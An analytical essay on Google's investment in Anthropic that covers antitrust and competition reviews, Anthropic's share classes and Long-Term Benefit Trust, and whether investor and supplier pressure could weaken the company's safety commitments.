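Anthropic also opposed the new proposal, telling the court a week later that the change would "significantly delay" any future investment by Google and give Anthropic's competitors an unfair advantage (MLex, *Anthropic intervention in US DOJ's Google search case still needed, company says*, 2025). On 4 April, Mehta denied Anthropic's request to give input on the remedies (Perlman, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*, 2025). Anthropic still filed papers in May, arguing that advance notice would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest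 in smaller AI companies and would probably stop such investments altogether (Godoy, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*, 2025).

That prediction seems exaggerated. A delay could make Google miss a funding round that closes within days, but it would matter much less for an agreement like the one from April 2026, which spreads payments over several years. Even with notice, the authorities would still have to persuade a court to block an investment.

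Mehta ruled on the remedies on 2 September 2025 and did not make Google sell Chrome. He did not have to decide whether Google should give up its Anthropic shares, because the plaintiffs had withdrawn their demand for a sale of the AI investments six weeks before the remedies hearing began. The two sides submitted competing drafts of the final judgment on 17 September (Google, 2025), and both appealed in early 2026. The appeals are unlikely to lead to a forced sale of the shares, because appeals courts rarely grant a remedy that the plaintiffs gave up.

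### Would the investments of 2026 change the answers?

In Britain, Anthropic's growth has probably removed one obstacle to a new inquiry. Parliament raised the threshold for British turnover to £100 million from January 2025, but Anthropic would pass it if Britain accounted for more than about 0.4% of the roughly $33 billion of revenue it earned worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. A new inquiry would then depend mainly on whether Google had material influence over Anthropic.

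Google still has no votes, and Anthropic is less financially dependent on it than in 2024. Google can withhold its last $10 billion if Anthropic misses its milestones, but that gives it little leverage over a company with so much cash after its listing. The computing contracts are a stronger reason to review the stake again. In 2024 the CMA relied partly on the fact that Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider. Google's contract now has a larger minimum than Amazon's, but it covers only a small part of Anthropic's computing commitments, so the CMA would probably reach the same conclusion, though less easily.

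The figures in the FTC's report are out of date. Google's total investment is now about 13 times the $2.55 billion the staff reported, and Anthropic's minimum spending commitment is about 40 times the earlier $3 billion. These increases strengthen the staff's concern that contracts could make it hard for a developer to leave. Their concern about technical barriers applies less to Anthropic, because it runs Claude on several companies' chips.

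American authorities would not have to show that Google has material influence over Anthropic. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts shares bought solely as an investment and not used to reduce competition. Google would have some difficulty relying on that exemption because it also supplies and competes with Anthropic. The authorities would still have to prove that harm to competition was likely, which the FTC did not try to do in its study.

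The listing has also made a forced sale more practical than it was in 2025, because Google could now sell its shares on a public market. Selling so large a holding would take time and could depress the share price, but Anthropic would not have to repay Google's investment. Anthropic's main direct loss might be the $10 billion that Google has yet to invest.

The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on 26 October 2026, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Curi describes the investigation as one into AI safety, which is separate from Google's shareholding.

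## Does the stake compromise Anthropic's independence and safety mission?

Google can't use its shares to overrule Anthropic on safety, because they don't let it vote for directors. It could still affect safety decisions as a supplier of chips that Anthropic needs, or as one of several large investors whose money makes fast growth easier and delay more expensive. There is better evidence for this general commercial pressure than for interference by Google, and most of it would remain even if Google sold its stake.

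### Who elects the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and shareholders elect the other three. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so the founders can fill all three seats if they agree.

| Share class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
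| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

New share issues cannot dilute the Class F share, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. That would slow down any investor trying to replace the directors.

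Google cannot gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, because Class N shares generally convert into voting shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Such a sale would not reduce the founders' voting power, because all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, however many there are. The buyer's votes would come at the expense of other public shareholders. If most of the shares not known to be Class N are Class A, a single buyer of Google's entire holding would have about 8% or 9% of the general vote.

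Such a buyer could gain the power to enforce the Trust's terms in court, which Google lacks. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can do this only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share, so the buyer would have about 16%, enough to qualify after a year.

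Google keeps the voting rights guaranteed by Delaware law, which generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on changes to a company's charter that would harm its rights. For example, Anthropic would need the approval of Class N holders to give their shares a smaller dividend than Class A shares. Google and Amazon appear to own most of Class N, so together they could probably block that change. This vote protects the value of their shares but gives them no say over whether Anthropic releases a model.

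Before the listing, other investors had more formal power than Google, which had no votes. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Under an earlier charter, some decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, and the list of those decisions was secret.

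### How strong is the Trust?

The Trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Zinner reports that they choose new trustees by majority vote, so investors have no vote on who joins.

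Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", meaning that its trustees run it to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people, as most trusts do. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. Money from investors such as Google may therefore have helped the Trust gain its majority sooner.

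Critics doubt that the Trust will use its power well. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) objects that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's listing papers put AI safety first among the Trust's areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees built a career in it, which supports his objection.

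The Trust could also lose its majority of four of the seven board seats. The board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one "designated" seat and let Anthropic's employees decide, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. If the committee and the employees both opposed the Trust's choice, the Trust would control only three seats.

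Another of the Trust's board seats became empty when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. By loops' count, this left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties.

All these weaknesses favour Anthropic's founders and employees, not Google. They matter for the safety mission because the founders could give in to commercial pressure themselves, and the Trust is supposed to be able to stop them.

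Secrecy was another common complaint. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque and noted that its rules were undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its listing papers, so outsiders can now check many of the rules.

Anthropic answers its critics mainly by pointing to the trustees' independence. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission". The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money if a safety delay lowered the share price. This is a good answer to the worry about investors, but it doesn't address the trustees' lack of experience in AI safety. Anthropic has also begun to publish an annual assessment of its progress. The *2026 Public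 Benefit Report* includes comments from the Trust.

The Trust does not normally decide whether Anthropic releases a model. Sharma explains that under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. They need approval from both the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on releases.

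### What Anthropic warns investors about

Google has more practical leverage over Anthropic as a supplier than as a shareholder. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". According to Lichtenberg, the cloud companies may put their own needs first when chips are short, learn about Anthropic's business, and favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

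The warning about competitors could apply to Google's shares in SpaceX, which also develops AI models. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean the problem has occurred.

A shortage of chips could affect safety work even if Google had no interest in that work. Anthropic uses the same computing capacity to serve customers, train models and run safety experiments. If Google delivered capacity late, Anthropic would have to decide which of these to cut, and safety experiments bring in no immediate revenue.

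There is little evidence that Google has used its position in this way. Neither the British nor the American regulator reported Google changing an Anthropic decision about safety, and the CMA found no sign in 2024 that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. The closest finding is an FTC example of a contract that tied a developer's model releases to the investor's cloud. The FTC did not name the companies, so the contract may not be Google's, and it concerned sales rather than safety. Zinner similarly writes that the 2026 agreements give suppliers important rights but are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

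Anthropic sided with Google on one policy question when it argued in the search monopoly case against forcing Google to sell its stake, but it had an obvious reason of its own to do so. Informal pressure would also be hard for outsiders to detect, especially if Anthropic's managers anticipated what Google wanted without being asked.

### What would a safety delay cost?

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in March, but its tests show the model could help attackers break into power grids. The company delays the release by 90 days to build better safeguards, so it misses the revenue target it had to meet to receive the rest of Google's money.

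Anthropic could lose at most $10 billion from Google. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private placement. Together with the $131.9 billion in cash it held in September, that makes about $249 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since. Google's remaining $10 billion would add only 4% to that total.

Losing this money would also hurt Anthropic much less than losing $10 billion of revenue, because Anthropic could offer the shares or notes Google would have received to someone else. At the listing price, it could raise $10 billion by selling new shares equal to about 0.9% of those outstanding. It might get a lower price after a disappointing quarter, but it could probably still raise the money.

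The delay itself would cost more. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September average nearly $18 billion a quarter, and it would still owe its minimum payments for computing during a delay. If the delay also cut a quarter's revenue by a fifth, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion at its third-quarter rate. It could afford this, but a delay of a year or more would be much harder to sustain.

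The threat of losing Google's money was more serious in April 2026, before Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and went public. The conditional sum was then $30 billion. Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing one of the redacted revenue targets.

The stock market may now put more pressure on Anthropic than Google does. A 10% fall from the listing price would reduce the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares by about $110 billion, 11 times the amount Google could withhold. Each founder owns about 240 million shares and would lose about $2 billion on paper, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

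### Do large investors push Anthropic to move faster?

Critics of Anthropic's commercial growth worry less about direct orders from investors than about the commitments their money makes possible. A company that raises billions can reserve more chips, but then it needs more revenue to pay for them. That revenue comes mainly from new models, so each delay becomes more expensive. Sharma argues that a board that budgets for growth but not for a pause has already biased its decisions. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance.

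Mowshowitz thinks the listing papers understate both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz takes them to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down much on its own.

Anthropic's safety rules have also become more permissive in one important respect. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outrun the company's safeguards. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion then. The current policy allows the company to go ahead, partly on the grounds that other developers are creating similar risks, if the board and the Trust agree.

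This change fits the critics' account, but it does not show that investors caused it. The policy's reasoning is about competing developers. Google is one of them, so it may put more pressure on Anthropic by improving Gemini than by owning shares.

Anthropic has long argued that it needs to build advanced models to do useful safety research. Some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable models, so researchers cannot fully test safeguards against those abilities on weaker models. Training such models costs billions of dollars. This is a good reason for a safety-focused company to accept large investments, but it doesn't justify releasing models quickly. Anthropic could study a powerful model for months before selling it, if it could afford to wait.

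Defenders can also argue that a non-voting investment compromises independence less than a voting one. That holds for board elections, but OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows the argument's limits. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later after what Stokel-Walker describes as an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors". Microsoft, the largest of those investors, had no board seat, but it offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. An independent review found that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown in trust, not AI safety, but Microsoft, as a supplier of money and chips, had still helped make the board's decision very hard to sustain.

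Google could make a similar offer to Anthropic's staff in a crisis. It would have less reason to, since mass departures could destroy much of the value of its stake. Employees who left for a competitor would lose their Class E voting shares, according to Rijo, so Google could not influence employee votes at Anthropic through the people it hired.

Having several rival backers protects Anthropic from some kinds of pressure but not others. If Google demanded exclusive access to a new Claude model, Amazon and Microsoft would object, and Anthropic could turn to them for computing. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, all three would lose marketplace fees, so none would have much reason to defend the delay against the others.

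### What does Google want from Anthropic?

Google profits when Anthropic does well, through its shares, cloud contract and fees on sales of Claude. Lichtenberg compares the investment to Microsoft's purchase of non-voting Apple shares in 1997, another case of a large technology company investing in a competitor.

Google earns more from its own models than from Claude. If a customer's business would bring either company $100 of profit, Google keeps all of it when the customer chooses Gemini, but when the customer chooses Claude, Google's shares entitle it to only about $13, plus whatever it earns from computing and fees. A delay to Claude would hurt Google less than it would hurt an investor who owned only Anthropic shares, because some customers would switch to Gemini and Anthropic would still owe Google its minimum cloud payments.

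Google is unlikely to pressure Anthropic to release a model too early. It has more reason to favour Gemini when chips are scarce or to use what it learns from the partnership to compete with Claude.

Google also has a financial interest in Claude's safety. A serious accident could destroy much of its stake, worth about $147 billion at the listing price, and governments might respond with rules that also restrict Gemini. But Google's interest in avoiding a disaster is weaker than the public's, because its losses as a shareholder could not exceed the value of its shares, while the harm to the public could be far greater.
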